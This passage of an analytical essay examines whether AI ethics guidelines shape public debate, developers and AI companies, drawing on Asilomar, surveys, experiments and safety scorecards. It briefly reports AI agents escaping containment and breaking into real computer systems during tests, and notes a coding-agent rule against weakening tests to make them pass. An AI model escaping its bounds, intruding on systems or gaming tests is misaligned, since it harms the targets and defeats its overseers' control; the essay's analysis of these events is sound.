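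Other writers want to change the question being debated. In 2026 Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde, computer scientists at Anglia Ruskin University in Cambridge, published a framework called the "Four As" in the journal *AI and Ethics*. People often treat the debate about advanced AI as a choice between accelerating and slowing down. Prakash considers this "too blunt", according to *Scientists release new 'four as' framework to tackle key ethical challenges* in The Brighter Side of News. The framework divides the debate into four problems and assigns each to whoever can enforce an answer.

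| Problem | Question | Who can enforce an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Do people keep effective control over what the system does? | Developers |
| Access | Who may obtain a capability that could cause serious harm? | Regulators |
| Authority | Which decisions may people hand over to the system? | Institutions that deploy it |
| Allocation | Who receives the benefits, burdens and power? | Governments |

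Prakash and van der Linde check that the problems are separate by imagining one of them fully solved and asking whether the others disappear. In one example, an AI agent with advanced hacking abilities passes its containment tests and stops whenever its operators interrupt it. Its developers might consider the control problem solved, but somebody still has to decide who may use the agent and whether it may act on critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

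Solving one problem can also make another worse. A regulator who lets only a few firms use a powerful model makes misuse harder but gives those firms more power. Prakash and van der Linde call this "cross-locus displacement". They regard a global slowdown as incomplete rather than wrong. Pausing a training run may give a laboratory time to improve its control of the next model, but it does not settle which medical or military decisions people may leave to existing models.

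The framework is useful for finding gaps. The Pro-Human declaration, for example, covers human control, delegated decisions and concentrated power, but none of its 33 principles directly addresses who may obtain a dangerous capability. People who used it as their agenda could easily forget to ask whether a model that helps to make pathogens should be available for anyone to download. Prakash and van der Linde find a similar imbalance in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They think its layers of monitoring and evaluation deal almost entirely with Action.

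*Who Can Say No?* (2026) shifts the same debate to the question of which identifiable people have the authority to act, without calling for anyone to slow down.

Either reframing can succeed only if other people take it up. Legislators might sort their questions under the four headings, for instance, but Prakash and van der Linde give no example of an institution that has adopted them. Replacing the question is also not neutral. Campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence are asking whether anyone should build it at all, and a debate about who may use it and which decisions it may make could go on for years without answering that question.

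### Terms and speakers

The clearest example of one document repeating another's wording concerns superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The Pro-Human declaration repeats both conditions almost word for word. But the institute promoted both documents, and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed both. The wording would be stronger evidence of influence if it appeared in a bill by a legislator with no connection to the institute.

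The term AGI has spread less in these documents. Wood and The Millennium Project wanted people to distinguish AGI from present AI, but the declaration refers only to "superintelligence" and "powerful AI systems", and the Ditchley Foundation's announcement doesn't mention AGI either. OpenAI probably did far more to spread the term when it welcomed the "AGI era" in September 2026, but it didn't provide the clear definition that Wood wanted people to share.

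The declaration's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious groups. Not all of them were new to the debate, but such a coalition can raise subjects that specialists leave out. The list of supporters can omit important parts of a group's position. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American federation of unions, supported the "spirit" of the principles and added its own statement, which asked for stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in AI research and objected to the idea that the adoption of AI is inevitable.

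### From a Delphi study to the United Nations

The Millennium Project's work is the best-documented case of a collective study moving towards an official agenda. It began with Wood's survey, which drew on interim findings from the project's study. Wood planned to feed the survey's answers back into that study.

The Millennium Project says that study led the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly to ask Jerome Glenn to form and chair a High-Level Expert Panel on AGI. The eight other participants took part in a personal capacity. They included Bengio, Russell, Jaan Tallinn, and experts from China, Bulgaria, Costa Rica, South Korea and Brazil.

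In 2025 the panel produced a report for the General Assembly, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), the report recommended a global observatory for AGI, international certification and a dedicated agency, and called for an emergency session of the Assembly.

The UN then went ahead with a different panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which Secretary-General António Guterres announced in February 2026. In the Fair Observer opinion piece, published that April, the writer complained that this panel overlooks AGI. The writer wanted Guterres to make AGI the panel's main subject, send the earlier report to all parties, and ask Bengio, a member of both panels, to start a working group. The writer also still called for the emergency session.

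This sequence shows that a study can get its organiser a hearing. Glenn went from running an online survey to chairing a panel of well-known researchers whose report was addressed to the General Assembly. But the Council of Presidents is a non-profit association of former Assembly presidents and cannot put anything on the Assembly's agenda. The Millennium Project's website calls the document the "UN AGI report", which makes it sound more official than it is.

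It is also unclear how much the survey's results influenced the panel's recommendations. Russell had taken part in the survey, Tallinn had answered the network's earlier questions, and Mariana Todorova, the Bulgarian member, wrote one of its scenarios. They might have recommended much the same things without seeing the ratings. A recommendation that the panel added or changed because of the survey's findings would be evidence of influence.

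The complaint about the UN's scientific panel does not prove that the AGI report failed, either. Governments agreed to create the scientific panel in September 2024, before Glenn's panel existed, so the scientific panel's broad remit may reflect timing more than a rejection of AGI. A panel can also study very capable systems without using the term "AGI". *Who Can Say No?* mentions a UN panel's list of options among the contributions to the autumn 2026 debate about the pace of frontier AI, so UN experts may have been discussing similar questions by then.

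Even a place on the agenda might not have achieved much, because the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, argued against creating the scientific panel.

### Letters and events

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its best-known open letter, which asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

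Pew Research Center found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38% in December 2022. Nobody can tell from these two polls how much of the increase was due to the letter, because ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 about a week before the letter. By August, many people had used a chatbot or heard a lot about one.

Research on news coverage has the same difficulty. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Media attention rose tenfold after the launch. The articles increasingly centred on experts and political leaders, and they associated AI more closely with danger. The letter falls within this period and may have contributed to the talk of danger, but the release of a product that millions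 could try more likely caused most of the rise in attention.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 had varied supporters, including five Nobel laureates and the actor Stephen Fry. In a poll the institute released with it, 64% of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. In a February 2026 poll, 69% of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited. The two figures cannot show a trend because the polls surveyed different groups and worded the question differently.

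Events may change public discussion more than documents do. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. The warning was not new, but this time it came from someone who had given up a job at a leading laboratory over it, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems. Those break-ins make it hard to say how much of the surge was due to Coxon.

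People at the launch of the King's principles also cited events to explain why the document mattered. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, called the principles important after mentioning an AI agent that had escaped its bounds. The King said the question of responsible use had become even more acute since September. LBC connected the launch to an industry warning, issued the same week, that advances in AI could undermine the encryption behind online banking.

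Documents could still have a slower effect that none of these studies would detect. Perhaps people took Coxon's warning seriously because earlier letters had made the idea of extinction through AI familiar. This is plausible but very hard to test, because a researcher would need a group of people who had never seen the earlier warnings.

A new guideline also has to compete for attention with many other initiatives. *Who Can Say No?* lists five from a single month of debate: a call to pace the frontier, a code of conduct for models, evaluators embedded in companies, the UN panel's options and a strategy for Europe, each with details to argue over. Journalists who have just covered several of these may not have room for another.

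### Whether AGI crowds out present harms

More attention to AGI could do damage if it distracted from harms that AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this objection within days of the 2023 letter. They argued that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices instead of imagined future minds.

Some advocates of AGI governance want attention to move away from present AI. The Fair Observer article calls ordinary AI concerns "secondary" and predicts that people will get past them, as they did with the year 2000 computer bug. Wood's milder complaint that people are preoccupied with today's AI also encourages this shift.

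Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others read about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how concerned participants were about different risks.

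The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is strong evidence that concern about AGI doesn't have to replace concern about something else. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

The experiments also partly support the advocates, since a few headlines were enough to change opinions. But people often forget headlines, and a change that appears just after reading may not last. The participants also did not read ethics guidelines, which are longer and much less dramatic.

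A survey of individuals cannot settle another version of the objection, which is about institutions. One person can worry about both biased hiring software and AGI, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings a year may have to drop a hearing on hiring software to hold one on AGI. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to track committee schedules, research budgets and news coverage over time, and check whether present harms get less attention and funding when AGI gets more.

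The Pro-Human declaration avoids some of this competition by covering both the protection of children from manipulative chatbots and the ban on superintelligence. An organisation that signs mainly to protect children therefore also endorses the ban. Critics and supporters can still choose which part to talk about. If journalists report only on children and chatbots, many people may join the debate about AI because of the declaration without learning anything about AGI.

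## Whether guidelines change what developers and researchers do

Guidelines could change research even if they don't affect public debate. The most direct way to find out is to show a guideline to some developers and not to others and compare their choices, but hardly anyone has done this.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

The best-known test of whether guidelines change decisions used the Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios. They based seven on dilemmas that programmers had posted on Stack Exchange and took the other four from an older study of business students.

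Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. For each vignette, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, they could download data onto a personal drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

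Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any vignette. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades inspections, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

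The code may still have had an effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment had a less than even chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 19 percentage points. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those without it. This gap was not statistically significant after McNamara and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. The correction was reasonable, because a gap that large would appear by chance on at least one of 11 questions about one time in four. But a code that improved one decision in ten would be well worth having, and the experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size.

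The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether the ACM's text adds anything to a general appeal to ethics. That is a harder test to pass than a comparison with no appeal. Some vignettes also left little room for improvement. On the question about the personal drive, 32 of the 34 students who weren't shown the code chose to stay at the office.

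Hypothetical choices between two actions may be a poor test of this code. According to Communications of the ACM, its principles are meant to guide deliberation in varied situations, not to serve as rigid rules. A team that argues over the code for a week might reach a decision that a two-option vignette doesn't offer. But choosing the honest option is easier in a questionnaire than in front of a manager with a deadline, so the code could have even less effect at work.

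News seemed to influence students more than principles did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the test-evading software, but 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues did not control which students had heard about the scandal, so those who follow such news may simply be more cautious. Still, people who write AGI guidelines could easily test whether adding descriptions of real accidents makes the text more persuasive. In a release from NC State (2018), where the experiment took place, Murphy-Hill called an up-to-date code admirable but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

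### What practitioners report

Much more evidence comes from asking people about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies try to build AI responsibly. The team started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers, ending the search in August 2025. They included only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people in industry and concerned AI rather than software in general. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies of this kind, so they know the field well but are not outsiders.

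Practice has changed a good deal since 2019. In early studies, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Studies since 2023 describe specialised staff, established fairness tests and internal policies. Some employers now include good documentation in workers' performance targets.

Developers also use guidelines and toolkits more than they used to. A 2020 study found that teams rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work. Four years later, some of the same researchers found data scientists and product managers adapting checklist items to their own projects. In another study, practitioners said a Google guidebook on human-centred AI had alerted them to risks to customers that they had overlooked. Advocates of guidelines hope for this kind of influence, although the guidebook offers practical design advice, not a declaration of principles.

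Laws and employers explain part of the change. European practitioners often said they knew about responsible AI because of the EU's privacy law, and many in the United States and Britain learned about it from company policy or public discussion. Australians, however, said their awareness came partly from their government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles.

Practitioners who know about ethics guidelines often don't act on them. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that practitioners lack expertise or training, and more than 120 report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. Over 100 report that guidance and tools are too abstract for real projects. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 executives, companies struggled to apply big technology firms' guidelines because the guidelines were not tied to particular stages of development. Many practitioners also have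 to fit their checks into whatever time the product schedule leaves, and fear that the checks are becoming a formality.

Most of this evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were part of 106 of the studies, and only two studies included controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues do not say which two. The review can therefore show that checklists spread while practice improved, but not how much of the improvement the checklists caused. A new law, for example, might lead a company to hire a fairness team, do more testing and use more checklists.

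The review also contains little about the people AGI guidelines are meant for. Most of its studies concern traditional machine learning, not generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may create different pressures.

### Guidance and daily work

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares what guidelines recommend with what developers do. It draws on 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, a survey of 130 AI practitioners and ten interviews. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted developers to involve outsiders partly to share decision-making power with them. Only 11% of practitioners gave this kind of reason for involving anyone, while 58% wanted to understand people's needs, usually those of customers or users.

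In the same survey, 28% of practitioners said that their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved the public in developing it. Another group, people who don't use the system, were affected according to 32% and involved by 11%. Some practitioners may not have followed the guidance because they had never read any of the 56 documents. But reading them might not have helped much. One interviewee reported serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers cared only about bad press.

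Even people who build AI agents, the systems closest to AGI in this research, may not think in the terms that guidelines use. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) gave 11 people who develop, market or sell such agents three dilemmas in which values such as fairness, privacy and performance conflicted. Most participants rarely argued from those values. Many instead talked about the law, company policy or business practice, and some thought the customer was responsible. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" The sample is too small to represent the industry, but a guideline that begins with a list of values would be of little use to this engineer.

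Practical advice doesn't guarantee that developers will read it either. For *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) built an online tool that turns ethical principles into advice for each stage of development, with a section for self-driving cars. They emailed a survey about it to 40 autonomous driving companies and received nine responses, two of them incomplete. The respondents found the tool relatable but wanted more detail and examples. The other companies may not care about ethics, or they may ignore most emailed surveys.

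### Instructions for coding agents

Developers can now write ethical expectations into the configuration files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) searched 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public software projects for statements that matched Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles. They used two language models to classify the files and checked samples by hand. They found at least one such statement in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

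| Principle | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% |
| Privacy protection and security | 15.1% |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% |
| Fairness | 5.6% |
| Contestability | 1.2% |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% |

These statements are much more specific than most ethics guidelines. One file forbids the agent from weakening tests just to make them pass. Gao and colleagues closely read 95 files on accountability. Of these, 60% required human approval before the agent could take certain steps, but only 16% called for a person to review the finished work.

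Ethics guidelines can't be credited with all of this. A programmer who tells an agent to keep passwords out of a public file may want to avoid a disaster at work, and may never have heard of the Australian principles. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the instructions may simply reflect good engineering. The gaps in the files support this reading. The principle of fairness covers discrimination, but none of the 93 fairness files the team read closely mentioned it, dealing instead with matters such as translation and access for disabled users.

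Nobody has tested whether the agents follow these instructions. Such a test would be easier than McNamara's, since a researcher can give the same agent the same task hundreds of times, with and without a particular instruction. Developers can also enforce some rules with permission settings, so an agent that ignores an instruction not to delete files still cannot delete them.

### Reviewers who can refuse

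Ethics codes seem to work better when they are enforced. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation that pools earlier studies, reports that codes, enforcement and support from top management all improve decisions and behaviour. *Good apples in good barrels* cites similar findings for strongly enforced codes but cautions that they rest on few studies. In research, the people best able to enforce a guideline are often those who control publication or funding.

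In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, began to require a statement of each paper's possible effects on society. It sent 13 technically strong papers that had raised ethical concerns to special reviewers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. The review therefore had consequences for 11 of more than 9,000 submissions. Most authors only had to add a few paragraphs about research they had already finished.

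NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. Under its 2025 rules, it rejected papers that lacked the checklist, but authors could answer "no" to a question if they gave a reason. The International Conference on Machine Learning has required an impact statement since 2024, but authors who see nothing worth highlighting can comply by copying a stock sentence it supplies.

Stanford University moved ethics review to the start of a project. From 2020, its institute for human-centred AI withheld grant money until researchers had described the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel could ask for changes. Bernstein and colleagues (2021) reported on the first 41 proposals in *Ethics and Society Review*. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through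 it again. The review covered real projects that researchers could still change, but the study had no comparison group, and people who have just received a grant may rate the process generously.

The panel filled a gap in American rules. A university's usual ethics board protects the people who take part in a study, and under federal regulations it should not consider the long-range effects of applying what the study finds. If an experiment in which an AI system rewrites its own code had no human participants, such a board might never review it.

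Conferences and universities have little power over the laboratories closest to AGI, which fund their own research and need not publish it. An internal board could play a similar role. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (Akbar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) combined a literature review with a survey and ranked governance bodies and oversight leaders among the most important motivators of ethical AI development. But unlike applicants to the Stanford institute, who could not overrule the panel, a company can overrule or dissolve its own board.

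### Asilomar, 1975

The most encouraging precedent comes from biology. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, so many laboratories could soon do similar experiments.

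In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The signatories could not punish anyone who went ahead, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California. The 2017 AI conference was later held at the same site. They argued for three days. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they could be sued if someone got hurt. The five organisers worked through the night on a statement, and the next morning nearly everyone voted for it.

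The statement sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and matched each class with precautions. Minimal-risk experiments required only ordinary good practice, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. High-risk experiments required airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Researchers were to postpone a few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

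The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biomedical research, had already formed an advisory committee, and it met the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 the agency issued detailed rules for the institutions it funded, and those that broke the rules risked losing their grants. It later cut the funding of Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles who had given patients abroad recombinant DNA without permission. As evidence grew that most experiments were safer than people had feared, the agency relaxed its rules.

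Researchers had the method and wanted to use it, but they followed the letter's request to stop. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a list of signatures. It is less clear whether the guidelines prevented any harm, because the danger turned out to be small.

Asilomar also complicates the case for writing guidelines collectively, because a small group of invited experts wrote the statement and it worked. But it did not secure public acceptance. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a panel of local residents had examined the safeguards. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra precautions, so consulting the public delayed the research but did not stop it.

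### What AGI research lacks

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, about as long as biologists had paused some recombinant DNA experiments after Paul Berg's 1974 letter. It drew far more signatures than Berg's letter, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

Funding probably explains much of the difference. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, and a single agency could make their guidelines a condition of funding. By contrast, AGI laboratories depend on investors and customers. Even in 1976 the agency's rules did not bind private companies, although many followed them voluntarily. Commercial rivalry was also weaker during the pause. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company to use the new method, more than a year after the conference.

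The biologists also knew which experiments they were postponing. A scientist can tell whether an experiment puts DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria, but two laboratories may disagree in good faith about whether a training run is a step towards AGI. A limit on computing power, which Jaan Tallinn mentioned to The Millennium Project, would come closer to the clarity of Berg's letter, but it would still be a rough measure because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware.

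Precautions were also easier to specify. Microbiologists had handled dangerous germs for decades and knew how airlocks and safety cabinets worked. They could also use weakened bacteria, which can't look for a way around their weakness. AI developers have less experience of containment, and it can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

Governments could attach safety rules to research grants, public contracts or access to publicly funded computers, which would give them some of the agency's leverage. These rules would reach university researchers quickly, but a company that didn't need public money could decline it.

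### Whether principles are useless

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt compared AI ethics with medical ethics, from which many AI guidelines borrow their principles. He argued that AI development lacks four things that make principles effective in medicine:

- **Common aims.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to recover, and doctors have a duty to put the patient first. Developers mainly serve their employers and customers, whose interests may conflict with those of other people.
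- **Professional history and norms.** Medicine has long traditions of what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable tradition.
- **Proven methods.** Hospitals have experience of turning principles into decisions, for example through ethics committees. AI has few methods that people have shown to work.
- **Accountability.** A doctor can lose the licence to practise. A programmer whom the ACM expels can carry on programming.

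The newer evidence supports most of Mittelstadt's argument. The engineer who compared an AI agent to OneNote did not recognise a duty to the victim of the robbery. Many practitioners find guidance too abstract and lack the methods Mittelstadt had in mind. Norms have improved most, since some companies now treat fairness tests as routine.

Hladikova and colleagues are more hopeful, and see medicine as proof that people can put abstract principles into practice. Both views can be right, since medicine did this with the help of institutions that AI doesn't have. Asilomar suggests that a field may not need all of those institutions. Molecular biologists had no licences to lose and no patients to put first, but they had fairly clear risks, familiar precautions and a funder that could enforce the rules.

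In *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), Luke Munn called AI principles meaningless, because people interpret words such as "fairness" in conflicting ways; isolated, because the industry and engineering education largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because nothing happens to a company that breaks them. Björn Lundgren's reply, *In Defense of Ethical Guidelines* (2023), argued that these criticisms do not justify the conclusion that the guidelines are useless.

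Lundgren's argument is stronger than Munn's. A vague principle can be made precise, as when the Asilomar statement listed the precautions for each class of risk. A principle with no means of enforcement can gain one if a funder or conference adopts it, and either would find it hard to enforce an unwritten rule. But Munn's complaints fairly describe many existing guidelines, and they would probably apply to a new AGI text with broad principles and no one to enforce them.

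Guidelines may also help people who already want to object. An engineer who thinks a test is inadequate can cite a published standard instead of relying on personal opinion, and may find it easier to refuse an order. This is plausible, but an objection can still fail. In the scandal behind McNamara's vignette, Volkswagen's engineers objected to the cheating software to management, not to the authorities, and the cars went on sale anyway.

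## Whether guidelines change what AI companies do

Guidelines for AGI research have to influence companies as well as individuals. An engineer can refuse an order, but a company's leaders decide how soon to train the next model and how long to test it. The Asilomar principle on race avoidance is useful to trace because it has been public since 2017 and several people who later led rival AI companies signed it.

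### The promise not to race

At least 90% of the attendees at Asilomar backed the principle that teams should cooperate instead of cutting corners on safety. The signatories of the finished list include Demis Hassabis, who already ran DeepMind; Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021; Elon Musk, who started xAI in 2023; and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, who now has his own company. Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman as a guest, and according to press reports he signed too.

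AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* records a resolution in which California's legislature endorsed all 23 Asilomar AI Principles, though such a resolution places no duty on any company.

The signatories' companies still raced each other. Google announced its own chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Musk registered xAI in March 2023 and later that month signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause. That spring, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, according to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and their companies kept releasing stronger models. By July 2026 Hassabis was describing "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", Hindustan Times reported.

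The principle doesn't require companies to slow down. They can compete hard and still share what they know about safety, and to some extent they have. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up a joint body for safety research in 2023, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

This cooperation had limits in the summer of 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, but that Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins in July and August. If Google had known in May and warned its rivals, they could have checked their own test environments sooner.

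The Future of Life Institute asked in an article on the principle how teams could review one another's work without giving away trade secrets. That problem remains. When METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to study how fast its AI was improving, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. A co-founder said the evidence could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

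In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026) covered the appeal in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The employees wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies best placed to cooperate, endorsed the letter, and so agreed that they still had no way to do so nine years after Asilomar.

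### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI was now speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI, and Musk and Hassabis expressed support.

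On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

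There is little reason to credit the race-avoidance principle for Amodei's decision to slow Anthropic down for the sake of safety, although he had signed it. He thinks that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, six years after he signed, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from. The reasons changed in the summer of 2026, and the new ones would have applied equally to someone who had never heard of Asilomar. Another of the 23 principles, which calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve themselves, fits Anthropic's recent steps more closely. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though the match could also be a coincidence.

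Anthropic acted alone, so the delay wasn't cooperation either. It is better evidence on whether competition rules out any restraint. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks in an industry where, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind. The share price rose 15.9% that day, although Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock at the day's close.

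As Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, so outsiders can't check the dates. The blog does accept that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which made the delay more believable than the essay did.

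KTVU reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, the researchers got their way, but it is unclear whether any published guideline helped them.

### Scoring the companies

It is hard to score how well a company follows vague principles. The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 are easier to score because they include specific actions, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to copy it).

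*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero here means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, since security teams have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences. But the commitments were supposed to build public trust, and a promise that nobody can check does little to build it. A high score doesn't necessarily show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without making any commitments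 to the White House.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each framework was to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable, and the company was not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. METR counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025. Two of the original signatories, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (then called Zhipu), still hadn't published a full framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

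The Seoul promise probably did more than most because it had a deadline and anyone could see whether a company had published a document. xAI released a draft of its framework on the day the February summit opened, so the deadline probably played a part. It is less certain whether the frameworks restrain anyone. The index's reviewers found that even the fuller ones sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

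For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026, before the summer's break-ins came to light. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard includes these grades:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
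| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The grades reflect what the reviewers think companies should do, whether or not the companies promised it. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. A company that thinks the standard is too high can dismiss a D more easily than it can dismiss the index's record of promises that companies themselves made and then changed.

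### Promises taken back

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both exclusions in February 2025, almost seven years later. Hassabis and a colleague defended the change in a blog post, arguing that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in developing AI.

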